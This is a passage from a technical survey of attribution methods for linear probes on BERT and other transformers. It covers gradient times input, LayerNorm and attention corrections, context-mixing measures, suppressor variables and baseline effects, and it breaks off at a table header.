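Using the correct class can also distort signed averages. Imagine a token that always supports the probe's prediction with a share of 0.3. If the probe has accuracy *a*, the token's average score for the correct class is

$$0.3a - 0.3(1-a) = 0.3(2a-1)$$

The token's signed average is 0.23 at 89% probing accuracy and 0.03 at 55%, although the token plays the same part in both probes. A signed average can therefore rise and fall with accuracy solely because of how it is calculated.

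Mohebbi and colleagues ranked the leading tokens by absolute score, which avoids this problem. But they also report that on CoordInv the scores of "and" and "but" follow accuracy across the layers. They describe those scores only as "normalized", so the scores may be signed. If they are, some of the match is automatic, because the factor 2*a* − 1 grows from 0.10 at layer 1 to 0.52 at layer 9, where accuracy peaks.

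### Measuring accuracy one token at a time

Klafka and Ettinger's single-word probes measure, without attribution, what each token vector contains. Each task was a binary question about a target word, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences. The probes had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and smaller and larger probes gave similar results. Klafka and Ettinger repeated the training 50 times for each position.

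Vectors from GPT provided a further check that the other words didn't reveal the answer. GPT processes text from left to right, so its vectors for words before the target can't contain information about the target, and probes on those vectors performed at chance.

BERT's vectors encoded number strongly across the sentence, but gender more locally. A probe on the subject noun predicted its gender almost perfectly, while probes on the other words were only about 75% accurate. The patterns were similar in longer sentences such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge."

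A probe might infer a noun's number by recognising the noun. To see how well other words' vectors identify the noun, Klafka and Ettinger trained probes to choose it from 30 options. Probes trained on BERT's vectors scored far above chance but well below 100%, which suggests that these vectors encode general features of the noun, such as number, more reliably than its identity.

Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, found related evidence without training a probe. They measured the distances between BERT's vectors for "is" and "are" in different sentences. They then made a simpler vector for each sentence by joining context-free vectors for the verb and one noun, and compared the distances between these vectors with the distances between BERT's. In sentences like "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the similarity between the two sets of distances was 0.524 when the noun was the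 subject ("doctors"), 0.478 when it was the other noun ("cars") and 0.440 when it was a random noun from outside the sentence. The verb's vector therefore reflects both nouns, but it reflects the subject more.

Some kinds of information are easier to find in a single token's vector than others. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, by [CLS] or by one randomly chosen token. With a multilingual BERT, the random token did better than [CLS] at identifying a sentence's sequence of phrases and their grammatical number. But on a test of whether a pronoun such as "themselves" agrees in number with its noun, the random token scored 0.586, while [CLS] scored 0.727 and the average scored 0.782.

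Single-token accuracy measures what information is available at a position, while attribution measures what a particular sentence probe uses from that position. The high attribution scores that Mohebbi and colleagues found for "a", "an" and "##s" on ObjNum therefore don't conflict with Klafka and Ettinger's results.

The two experiments also shared almost no relevant tokens. Klafka and Ettinger used "the" as their only article and chose nouns and verbs that every model stored as whole words, so their sentences had no "a", "an" or "##s". Running both methods on the same SentEval sentences would give a better comparison.

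A token can score highly even when its own vector is useless for the task. [SEP] would do so if only the averaging of token vectors revealed sentence length, and a probe trained on just the [SEP] vector would then perform at chance.

### Where GridLoc agrees with attribution

GridLoc, the probe that learns its own token and layer weights, is another point of comparison. Niu and colleagues trained it on all ten SentEval tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each.

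On most tasks, the highest token weights fell on the same words that attribution picked out:

| Task | GridLoc's highest weights | Highest attribution scores in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| SentLen | [CLS] | [SEP] and the full stop, in higher layers |
| Tense | the verb, or an ending such as "##ed" | "##ed", "##s" |
| ObjNum | the object noun, or its ending | "a", "an", "##s" |
| BShift | the swapped words | the swapped words |
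| CoordInv | the conjunction | "and", "but" |

The agreement on BShift and CoordInv is encouraging because the methods are so different. But the evidence from GridLoc is mostly visual. Niu and colleagues published weight plots for a few sentences per task and said that almost every sentence showed a similar focus on one token across layers, but they didn't count how often each kind of token got the highest weight.

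The disagreement on SentLen arises because Mohebbi and colleagues left [CLS] out of their average, so it could not receive a score. On ObjNum, their frequency threshold excluded most individual nouns.

### Doubts about explaining results by layer

Niu and colleagues also question whether layer depth explains where BERT keeps linguistic information. Jawahar and colleagues (2019) reported accuracies on the Tense task that differ by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11. Such a small gap can come from random variation in training, and accuracy also depends on how well the probe generalises.

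They numbered the surface tasks 1, the syntactic tasks 2 and the semantic tasks 3, and compared these numbers with each task's best layer across all their runs. The rank correlation was 0.503, which looks like moderate support for the expected order, but it fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks. Surface information tends to be lower in the network, but the tasks labelled syntactic and semantic hardly differed in depth. On a task about the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, GridLoc gave the most weight to different kinds of word at different layers. Prepositions received their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3.

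The layer with the highest accuracy may also come long after the information first becomes available. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured what each layer adds to the one before it. They trained one probe on both layers together and another on the earlier layer alone, then subtracted the second probe's accuracy from the first's. In English BERT, part-of-speech accuracy peaked at layer 4 for words with their most common tag and at layer 7 for words with a less common one, but the largest gain came at layer 1 in both cases. They tested BERT models for seven languages, and the patterns varied among them.

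In the 2021 results, accuracy on BShift is highest at layers 7 to 10, but 27 of the 34 points gained after layer 1 come at layers 2 and 3. The correlation between token scores and swapped words also rises over the first few layers, so both measures suggest that BERT encodes the swap early. On CoordInv, the largest gain from one layer to the next is five points, at layer 6. These gains are simple differences in accuracy, so they can miss new information in a layer that also loses some of the old.

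### Which conclusions the results permit

In the table, "high" accuracy means well above a suitable baseline, such as the accuracy of a probe on context-free vectors. The conclusions also depend on the attribution scores describing the probe correctly.

| Accuracy | Token scores | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | The same few tokens dominate in most sentences | The probe relies largely on the vectors at these positions. Other positions may hold the same information. |
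| High | Several tokens strongly support the same answer | The probe has several cues. It may not need any particular one. |
| High | Thinly spread | The average vector contains the information, but no single token explains the prediction. |
| High | A token type scores highly but occurs in few sentences | The type matters where it occurs. It can't explain most of the accuracy. |
| Equal at two layers | Different tokens dominate | The two probes reach the same accuracy in different ways. |
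| Equal at two layers | The same tokens dominate | The probes rely on the same positions, but perhaps on different information there. |
| Near chance | Any pattern | The scores describe a weak probe. They don't locate the property in BERT. |
| High for a probe on one token | Low for that token in a sentence probe | The token's vector contains the information, but the sentence probe makes little use of it. |
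| Near chance for a probe on one token | High for that token in a sentence probe | The token moves the logit, but that probe found little in its vector to separate the classes. |
| Wrong on a particular sentence | Positive for the correct class | These tokens count against the answer the probe gave. The negative scores explain its mistake. |

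## From positions in a layer to words in the sentence

The word "and" is among the highest-scoring tokens on CoordInv, especially in the higher layers, but the word itself doesn't show whether the clauses have been swapped. In "the glass broke and i cut myself ." and "i cut myself and the glass broke .", "and" is the fourth word, so BERT starts with an identical vector for it in both. By layer 9 the two vectors differ, as Mohebbi and colleagues found for coordinators across the test set. In this pair, the difference can only have come from the other words, through attention, so a probe that tells the two sentences apart by the vector at "and" is using evidence from the clauses on either side.

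Most tokens are harder to interpret. On the Tense task, "##ed" might score highly at layer 9 because its vector still marks a past-tense ending, or because the vector has absorbed the tense of other verbs in the sentence. The score would look the same in both cases.

### How much of a word remains in its vector

Researchers often assume that a token vector in a higher layer still stands for its word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, listed several probing studies among the work that relies on this assumption without checking it. They used gradients inside BERT, without a probe, to measure how much of each word remains in its vector.

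Their measure compares a token vector at layer *l* with the vectors BERT started from. For token *j*, it takes the slopes of all 768 numbers in the layer vector with respect to all 768 numbers in the starting vector of token *i*. It combines these slopes into one norm and divides by the total for all the tokens in the input:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\left\|\partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i\right\|}{\sum_k \left\|\partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k\right\|}$$

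Here *x* is a starting vector and *h* is a layer vector. When *i* and *j* are the same token, the result is the share of the token's layer vector attributed to its own starting vector. Brunner and colleagues calculated this share for 21,723 tokens from 408 sentence pairs.

| Layer | Median share of a token in its own vector | Tokens whose vector depends more on another token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
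| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so if every token contributed equally to a vector, each would account for about 1.7% of it. At layer 12, a typical token still contributes about six times that share to its own vector, but the other tokens together contribute almost 90%. The shares may be higher in the SentEval sentences, which are shorter. Most of the context comes from nearby words, although distant ones contribute more in the higher layers.

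A token can remain recognisable even when its share is small. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to reconstruct each token's starting vector from its layer 12 vector, then looked for the closest starting vector in the same input, which was the right one 93% of the time. The test is fairly easy, since there are only a few dozen candidates and the starting vectors also encode position. Still, the layer 9 vector at "and" can probably be identified as belonging to "and". The part of the vector that identifies the token doesn't help detect an inversion, because it is present in both versions.

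Other measurements suggest less mixing. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues compared the sizes of the contributions that a token's context and its own previous vector make to its new vector in one attention block. The context's share was considerably below half.

Modest mixing in each layer can add up. If every layer kept 80% of the old vector and took 20% from context, 0.8¹², or about 7%, of the starting vector would remain after 12 layers, not counting any of it that returned through other tokens.

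This doesn't explain the low share that Brunner and colleagues found after just one layer, but differences between the measures might. Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of the separate influences, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the context vectors first, then measure the size of the sum. If two words contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their sizes add up to 2, but their sum has size 0. Brunner and colleagues' measure is also a gradient norm, so it describes how sensitive a vector is to each word, not how much the word contributed. The exact percentages therefore depend on the method, and 10.7% shouldn't be read as the amount of a word left in its vector.

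### Backpropagating to the input words

The most direct way to score words is to continue the gradient calculation from the probed layer back through BERT to the input vectors. BERT's weights can stay frozen, since the calculation only needs gradients with respect to the vectors. Unlike at a mean-pooled layer, these gradients differ between tokens, because each input vector affects the probe through different operations.

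At the probed layer, gradient times input divides a linear probe's logit exactly among the token vectors, apart from the bias. This exactness is no longer guaranteed when the attribution is extended back through the network to the words in the sentence. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to the network's attention heads and its normalisation step, LayerNorm.

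**Attention weights depend on the input.** A token affects a head's output in two ways. It supplies a vector to the weighted sum, and it helps to determine the weights. Gradient times input counts both effects, so the scores no longer add up to the output. Ali and colleagues showed that, for one head,

$$\sum R_{\text{in}} = \sum R_{\text{out}} + 2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

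*R* is gradient times input, *f* is the output being explained, and *y* is the head's output vector at position *j*. The covariance is between the matching scores *q*, which determine the attention weights, and the token vectors *x*. It is rarely zero, because the head calculates the scores from those same vectors.

For example, suppose an attention head with one-number vectors has a query of 1 and attends to two tokens, A = 1 and B = −1, whose numbers serve as both keys and values. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Gradient times input gives 1.09 to A, 0.09 to B and 0.42 to the query. The total is 1.60, more than twice the output. B's score is positive even though B lowers the output, because moving B towards zero would also increase B's attention weight.

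**LayerNorm makes the total almost vanish.** LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and it does the same to (6, 2). Since doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, the slopes multiplied by the inputs must cancel out. A small constant ε, which prevents division by zero, makes the cancellation slightly imperfect:

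$$\sum R_{\text{in}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}(x)} \sum R_{\text{out}}$$

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total gets through. The individual products can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

This affects BERT because it applies LayerNorm to the sum of each token's three starting vectors before layer 1. The dot product of that sum and its gradient is therefore almost exactly zero for every word, however important the word is. A researcher who uses plain gradient times input should at least compute the scores after this first normalisation.

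Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's dividing factor as constants when calculating gradients. The network runs as usual, but the backward pass uses the values it has already computed and ignores how they depend on the input. In PyTorch, this takes a call to `detach()` in each place:

```
weights = softmax(scores).detach()
scale   = (1 / sqrt(variance + eps)).detach()
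```

The rest of the calculation is ordinary gradient times input. In the example, A now scores 0.88 and B scores −0.12, which add up to the output of 0.76. In a full network, the total can still differ slightly from the output, probably because of bias terms.

Ali and colleagues tested the change on several datasets, including film review sentences that a transformer had learned to classify as positive or negative. In one test, they replaced every token with an "unknown" token, then restored the originals from the highest score to the lowest. If the scores are good, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly. In the other test, they removed tokens in order of absolute score, starting with the smallest, which should change the output as little as possible.

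| Treated as constant | Probability while restoring tokens (higher is better) | Error while removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| LayerNorm factor | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 |
| Random order of tokens | 0.664 | 3.97 |

Most of the improvement comes from LayerNorm. The networks in these tests were trained for their tasks, so the size of the improvement may differ for a probe on frozen BERT. The algebra still applies because the gradient passes through the same operations.

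The remedy gives too little credit to a word that affects a prediction mainly by redirecting attention. In the example, the query now scores zero, even though changing it from 1 to 0 would have given both tokens a weight of 0.5 and made the output 0. This could be a problem on BShift, where swapping two words changes how they draw on their neighbours.

If the LayerNorm factor is treated as constant, each word's score also splits into parts for the vocabulary entry, the position and the text segment, because the starting vector is the sum of a vector for each. This split is particularly useful on CoordInv and BShift, where both versions of a sentence contain the same words.

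Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of whether scores add up by returning to gradient norms. In *Jacobian Scopes*, they choose a direction in a language model's final vector and measure how far a small change to each input token could move the vector in that direction. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. They used directions related to the model's next-word prediction, but a linear probe's weight vector would work the same way.

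Of Liu and colleagues' three variants, the one closest to a probe uses the fixed direction for one target word. When they deleted the highest-scoring tokens from the input, this variant did better than gradient times input in six of twelve comparisons and worse in the other six, so neither method has a clear advantage for a fixed direction.

### Measuring the mixing directly

Another approach measures how much each token contributes to the others in every layer, regardless of how a probe will use the result. All three researchers on the 2021 probing study later worked on such methods.

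*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) starts with the attention norm described earlier, which measures the size of the vector one token adds to another. It also includes the previous vector that each layer adds back in and both of the layer's LayerNorm steps. It leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, because the network's nonlinear function makes that effect hard to divide among tokens.

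GlobEnc then combines the layers using rollout, which multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the products. Suppose that in layer 1 the vector at "cut" takes 70% from "cut" and 30% from "glass", while the vector at "and" doesn't change. In layer 2, the vector at "and" takes 60% from its own position and 40% from "cut". Its final shares are 60% for "and", 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% for "cut" and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% for "glass".

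On BERT models trained for three classification tasks, GlobEnc's scores had rank correlations of 0.77, 0.78 and 0.72 with a version of gradient times input. For raw attention weights combined by rollout, the correlations were −0.11, −0.06 and 0.12. Including only the first LayerNorm in GlobEnc was worse than including neither. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.73 with neither, −0.21 with only the first and 0.77 with both. The two LayerNorms have unusually large weights that partly cancel out, so leaving out only one distorts the scores.

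GlobEnc is also fast to compute. Modarressi and colleagues needed about two hours to calculate an adapted version of the 2019 gradient measure for 256 sentences, and about five seconds for all their attention-based scores. However, the evaluation depends on gradient scores being a good standard. If those scores are misleading, any scores that match them will be misleading too.

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), measures how much one token contributes to another within a layer. To score the contribution of "glass" to "and", it sets the value vector of "glass" to zero in every head and recalculates the layer's output at "and". The score is the cosine distance between the new output vector and the original. The query and key vectors stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. Unlike GlobEnc, Value Zeroing includes the feed-forward network, because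 it compares the outputs of the complete layer.

The 2023 study tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the plural subject "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". A good score should show that the vector at the masked position depends on "pictures". The researchers also trained probes to predict singular or plural from that vector at each layer.

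The probes tended to do better in layers where Value Zeroing gave more weight to the decisive word, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across the layers of pre-trained BERT. For gradient times input, calculated from BERT's own word prediction, the correlation was −0.96. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing individual layers.

That conclusion goes too far, because the two scores measure different things. At layer 2, the vector at "pictures" can still influence the prediction through ten more layers. By layer 11, the masked position may already contain the information about number, so changing the vector at "pictures" should have little effect. A correct gradient score would then fall from layer to layer while the probe on the masked position improved, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The result is a good reason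 not to use gradient scores to measure mixing, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about what the output depends on.

In the study's other test, which bears more directly on input words, the researchers blanked out each word and recorded how much the probability of the right answer fell. Of all the methods they compared, Value Zeroing, combined across layers, correlated most strongly with these changes, but the correlation was only 0.26 for pre-trained BERT and 0.31 after further training. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used Value Zeroing to compare how much different grammatical cues contribute to a target word's vector.

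Multiplying a probe's score by these measures can misstate how much each word contributes to that score. The measures describe the size of each word's contribution to the whole vector, while a linear probe uses only one direction in it. Suppose the vector at "and" scores 2 and GlobEnc's shares are 60%, 28% and 12%. The three words would get 1.2, 0.56 and 0.24, but "glass", with a 12% share, could supply nearly all of the vector's component in the probe's direction. In the CoordInv example, this calculation would give most of the score to "and", the one word whose starting vector is the same in both versions.

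### Splitting a probe's decision through attention heads

TokenScore avoids this problem because it follows the probe's own direction back through the attention heads. Popovič and Färber introduced it in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (April 2026) for their probes of relations, such as that between a bridge and the river it crosses. They used three Llama models and one Qwen model, all with 1 to 8 billion parameters and all processing text from left to right.

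The probe takes its input from the position just before the model writes the name of the second thing. It doesn't read the full token vector there. Its features are individual numbers from what each attention head adds at that position. A head's output is a weighted sum over the preceding tokens, so the contribution of source token *j* through head *h* to position *t* is

$$\Delta_h(t,j) = W_{O,h}\,\big(\alpha_h(t,j)\, v_h(j)\big)$$

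where α is the attention weight, *v* the value vector and $W_{O,h}$ the matrix that converts the head's result into part of the model's main vector. Adding up these contributions over *j* gives the head's whole output. Each feature *m* is one number from that output, in dimension $d_m$ of head $h_m$, and it divides among the source tokens in the same way. The score for token *j* is

$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m \,\big[\Delta_{h_m}(t,j)\big]_{d_m}$$

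$\Delta W_m$ is the probe's weight on feature *m* for the predicted relation, minus a weighted average of its weights on *m* for the other relations. With only two relations, this is the difference between their weights on *m*, so TokenScore explains the difference between the two logits.

Suppose a probe has a single feature with a weight difference of 2. If "crosses" contributes 0.5 to the feature, "bridge" 0.3 and "the" −0.1, the feature is 0.7. Multiplying each word's contribution by 2 gives scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2, which add up to 1.4, the feature's contribution to the decision. This is exact because the probe is linear and the attention weights are known once the model has run.

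Using separate heads as features didn't reduce accuracy. With five relations and five training examples of each, these probes were 89.7% to 91.1% accurate, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 87% for probes on the combined attention output. On a harder test with 16 relations, the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell to between 67% and 72%.

Popovič and Färber also used TokenScore to check for lexical shortcuts, where a probe recognises a relation by words that often accompany it. "Bridge", for example, often appears in sentences about crossing a river, but the word alone doesn't establish that anything crosses it. As reported earlier, the average correlation between token scores and how typical a word is of the predicted relation was weak, and the two agreed strongly in only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' errors. They conclude that such cues may contribute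 to the probes' decisions but aren't the main basis for them.

The evidence for this is weaker than the low percentages suggest. An error counted as strong agreement only if it had a rank correlation of at least 0.30 across all the tokens in the text, and an error caused by one word among forty could easily fall below that threshold. The percentages also leave out correct predictions, which can depend on shortcuts too. And almost half of the positive score fell on words characteristic of the predicted relation.

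TokenScore also goes back only one step. Layer 10 computes the value vector for "crosses" from the layer 9 vector at that position, which already contains information from earlier words. A high score for "crosses" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a high score for "and" in BERT, except that in a left-to-right model the information can't come from later words.

For BERT, a researcher could apply the same formula to a probe that reads the attention heads' outputs. But the standard mean-pooled probe reads a layer's final vectors, after the feed-forward network and LayerNorm, so the exact division among source tokens no longer holds.

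### Choosing between layer positions and input words

Scores for layer positions are suitable for claims about where in a layer the probe gets its information, but claims about the role of words in a sentence need scores traced back to the input.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Which vectors in layer 9 does the probe's output depend on? | Gradient times input at layer 9 |
| Which words in the sentence does the prediction depend on? | Gradient times input at the starting vectors, with attention weights and LayerNorm factors held constant |
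| Which tokens shaped the vector at "and"? | Value Zeroing for one layer, GlobEnc for several |
| From which positions did attention heads bring the information the probe reads? | TokenScore, if a linear probe reads the heads' outputs |

With a linear probe, attribution scores for positions in a layer are exact and simple to calculate. Extending the attribution back to the input words adds approximations inside BERT, so it is worth doing only when the claim is about words. The report should describe a layer score as belonging to "the vector at *and* in layer 9" and an input score as belonging to "the word *and*".

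Calculating both scores for the same sentences can settle some of the ambiguous cases. If "##ed" scores highly at both layer 9 and the input, the ending itself is probably important evidence. If it scores highly only at layer 9, and another verb scores highest at the input, the vector at its position probably carries that verb's tense. For CoordInv, comparing the original and inverted versions of each sentence is most informative, because "and" can score similarly in both without helping the probe tell them apart.

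## How gradient scores mislead

With a linear probe, gradient times input divides the logit exactly among the token vectors. But other divisions also add up to the same logit, and a token can change the logit without carrying any information about the property the probe is meant to detect. Further problems arise when the probe has a hidden layer or when scores are traced back through BERT.

### The choice of zero

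In the three-token example, the projections are 2.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Now subtract (1, 0) from every token vector and raise the bias by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. The vectors become

$$h_A = (1, 1), \qquad h_B = (-1, 1), \qquad h_C = (0, -2)$$

The pooled vector moves from (1, 0) to (0, 0), but the logit is still 0.5. In any sentence, the subtraction lowers the weighted sum by 1 and the new bias adds 1 back, so the two probes always make the same predictions. But the projections are now 1.5, −0.5 and −1. By absolute value, C now ranks above B, and its share of the total has risen from zero to a third.

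In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this problem with handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixel values between 0 and 1, then made a copy for values between −1 and 0 by adjusting only the biases in its first layer. The two networks had identical outputs and gradients, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline each produced different heatmaps for them. Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline fixed the problem for this shift, but not for one that added a checkered pattern to every image.

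BERT vectors contain a shift of this kind. Each layer ends with a LayerNorm step that adds the same learned vector to every token, and with a zero baseline, each token's score includes that constant's contribution. Researchers can also introduce a shift by subtracting the average vector before training. If weight decay applies to the weights but not to the bias, the trained probe makes the same predictions with or without the subtraction, but the token ranking may differ. If almost all the tokens in a sentence have scores of the same sign, a shared constant may dominate those scores.

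A baseline that moves with the data removes the dependence. If μ is the average token vector in the training set, the score becomes

$$\text{Score}(h_i) = \frac{w \cdot (h_i - \mu)}{n}$$

Subtracting the mean token vector μ from each token vector cancels any constant added to all of them. The resulting scores add up to the sentence's logit minus the logit of a sentence made only of average tokens. They measure how a token differs from a typical one, which is easier to interpret than its difference from a zero vector that BERT may never produce. But μ averages over articles, nouns and full stops, so it isn't a neutral reference either.

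When the probe is linear, differences between tokens in the same sentence don't require a baseline. A's projection exceeds B's by 2 before and after the shift. The shift changes how the three tokens rank by absolute value, but not their signed order. Mohebbi and colleagues ranked token types by absolute value with an implicit baseline of zero, so the choice of baseline alone could have moved some types up or down in their plots.

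### Long vectors and large dimensions

A projection depends on a vector's length as well as its direction:

$$w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the token vector and the probe's weights. With weights of (1, 0.5), the vector (1, 0.5) points in the probe's direction, and its dot product with the weights is 1.25. The vector (−3, 10) is about 80 degrees from that direction but roughly nine times as long, and its dot product is 2. The longer vector's higher score correctly describes its effect on the logit, but doesn't mean that it represents the past tense more clearly.

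LayerNorm limits how much token vectors differ in length. Before its learned scaling, it gives every token vector the same length, √768, or about 27.7. The scaling then multiplies each of the 768 numbers by its own factor, so a few dimensions can end up much larger than the others.

Weight decay makes a probe depend more on dimensions with large values. Suppose one dimension of the [SEP] vector is +10 or −10 depending on tense, while another dimension, in the main verb's vector, is +1 or −1, and both always indicate the tense correctly. A small weight on the larger value has the same effect as a large weight on the smaller one, and weight decay penalises large weights. The trained probe therefore gives the first dimension ten times the weight of the second, so [SEP] contributes 100 times as much to the logit as the verb, although the two vectors are equally informative about tense. If the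 researcher rescales both dimensions to the same spread before training, each token contributes half.

To look for this effect, a researcher can break a token's score into its 768 products and check whether a few of them make up most of the total. If they do, the researcher can standardise the dimensions, retrain the probe and compare the rankings. A token type that ranks first only with the original vectors probably does so because of scale. But standardising can also inflate dimensions that hardly vary and contain mostly noise, so it is better to report both rankings.

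### Small scores for confident predictions

When the output is a probability, strong evidence can score lower than moderate evidence. This can happen even with a probe whose bias is zero and a sentence in which only one token affects the logit. If the token contributes 1.5, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.149 and gradient times input gives the token 0.22. If it contributes 5, the slope is 0.0066 and the token gets 0.03. The score peaks at a contribution of about 1.5 and then falls, because the sigmoid flattens out (saturates) and its slope shrinks faster than the contribution grows.

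Unnormalised averages give extra weight to uncertain sentences, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose "##ed" contributes 3 to the logit in sentences where the probe gives the correct class a probability of 99%, and "perhaps" contributes 0.5 in sentences where it gives 50%. Their average scores are 0.03 and 0.125, so "perhaps" ranks far higher despite contributing less to the logit. Average scores can also fall from one layer to the next because the probe has become more confident, which is easy to mistake for a loss of importance. Plotting each sentence's total absolute score against its predicted probability reveals the problem, since the totals shrink as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

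Explaining the logit or normalising within each sentence again fixes this. Integrated gradients also helps. It gives 0.32 and 0.49 for the contributions of 1.5 and 5, so the stronger evidence ranks first. Normalising doesn't correct the effect of a saturated hidden unit, which can change the proportions between tokens in the same sentence, as in the earlier example where C moved from last place to first.

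### Tokens that cancel noise

A probe may need a token whose vector contains no information about the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel contains the signal of interest *s* and a disturbance *d*, such as the heartbeat. The second contains only the disturbance:

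$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, and recovers *s* exactly. The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

A suppressor can even get a larger weight than an informative channel. In another of their examples, the first channel's correlation with the class label is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

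The same thing could happen between token vectors. Suppose the verb's vector contains *s* + *d* in one dimension, where *s* is 1 for past and −1 for present, and *d* reflects something irrelevant, such as the topic. The [SEP] vector contains only *d*, in another dimension. A tense probe with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. Leaving out the division by *n*, its scores are:

| Tense | *d* | Verb's score | [SEP]'s score | Logit |
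|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Present | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Past | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | −2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

[SEP] has the same scores in both tenses, and a probe trained on its vector alone would do no better than chance. Yet in the second row, [SEP] appears to be the reason for the answer "present", while the verb appears to count against that answer. In the third row, [SEP] appears to be the evidence for "past".

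The choice of attribution method makes little difference. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a two-feature problem in which correlated noise affects both features but only the first depends on the class. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation *c*, the optimal weights have the ratio

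$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger than the informative feature's. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction) all credit the suppressor. Measuring how much worse the classifier performs without each feature also credits the suppressor, because the classifier does rely on it, so this test can't expose the problem. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same weakness experimentally in many popular methods.

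Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which makes [SEP]'s score in the table a false positive. The score is still correct as an account of what the probe's output depends on. The mistake is to infer from the probe's use of the [SEP] vector that BERT stores tense there. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the similar point that a model that appears to use a particular attribute may use it only to remove related variation from other, informative variables.

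Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern, which is the covariance of each feature with the classifier's output:

$$a = \text{Cov}(x, x)\,w$$

In their second example, this turns weights in the ratio 1 to 2 into a pattern in the ratio 1 to 0. A simpler test for tokens, based on the same idea, is to subtract a token type's average score in present-tense sentences from its average in past-tense ones. In the table, the difference is 2 for the verb and 0 for [SEP]. If a sentence doesn't contain the type, its score there should count as zero, since the presence of a token like "##ed" is itself a cue.

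This test suits a linear probe, whose weights are the same for every sentence. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the approach to non-linear models and single predictions. Its method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model around one input with a linear function, then transforms the weights to reduce the influence of suppressors. On a set of artificial image tasks, PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than the other methods tested.

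This objection is weaker for some of the 2021 findings, which have independent support. The t-SNE maps show that [SEP] vectors vary with sentence length, and the cosine distances show that the vectors at "and" and "but" change when the clauses swap places. These tokens are therefore unlikely to be pure suppressors on those tasks, although noise cancelling could still explain part of their scores.

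### Preferences that appear with random labels

Attribution scores can show a regular pattern even when there is nothing to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this with randomly labelled 20-token sequences. They made three datasets, each with 8,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test sequences. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and each sequence in the third was a random ordering of the same punctuation marks.

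Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base-uncased and ModernBERT, a 2024 model in the same family, ten times on each dataset with different random seeds. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance. They then applied six attribution methods and recorded which token had the highest score in each test sequence. Without bias, each position should have the highest score in about 5% of sequences.

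They measured the departure from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 (an even spread) to 1. The table gives the distances for plain gradients, with those for gradient times input in brackets.

| Dataset | BERT, positions | ModernBERT, positions | BERT, words | ModernBERT, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
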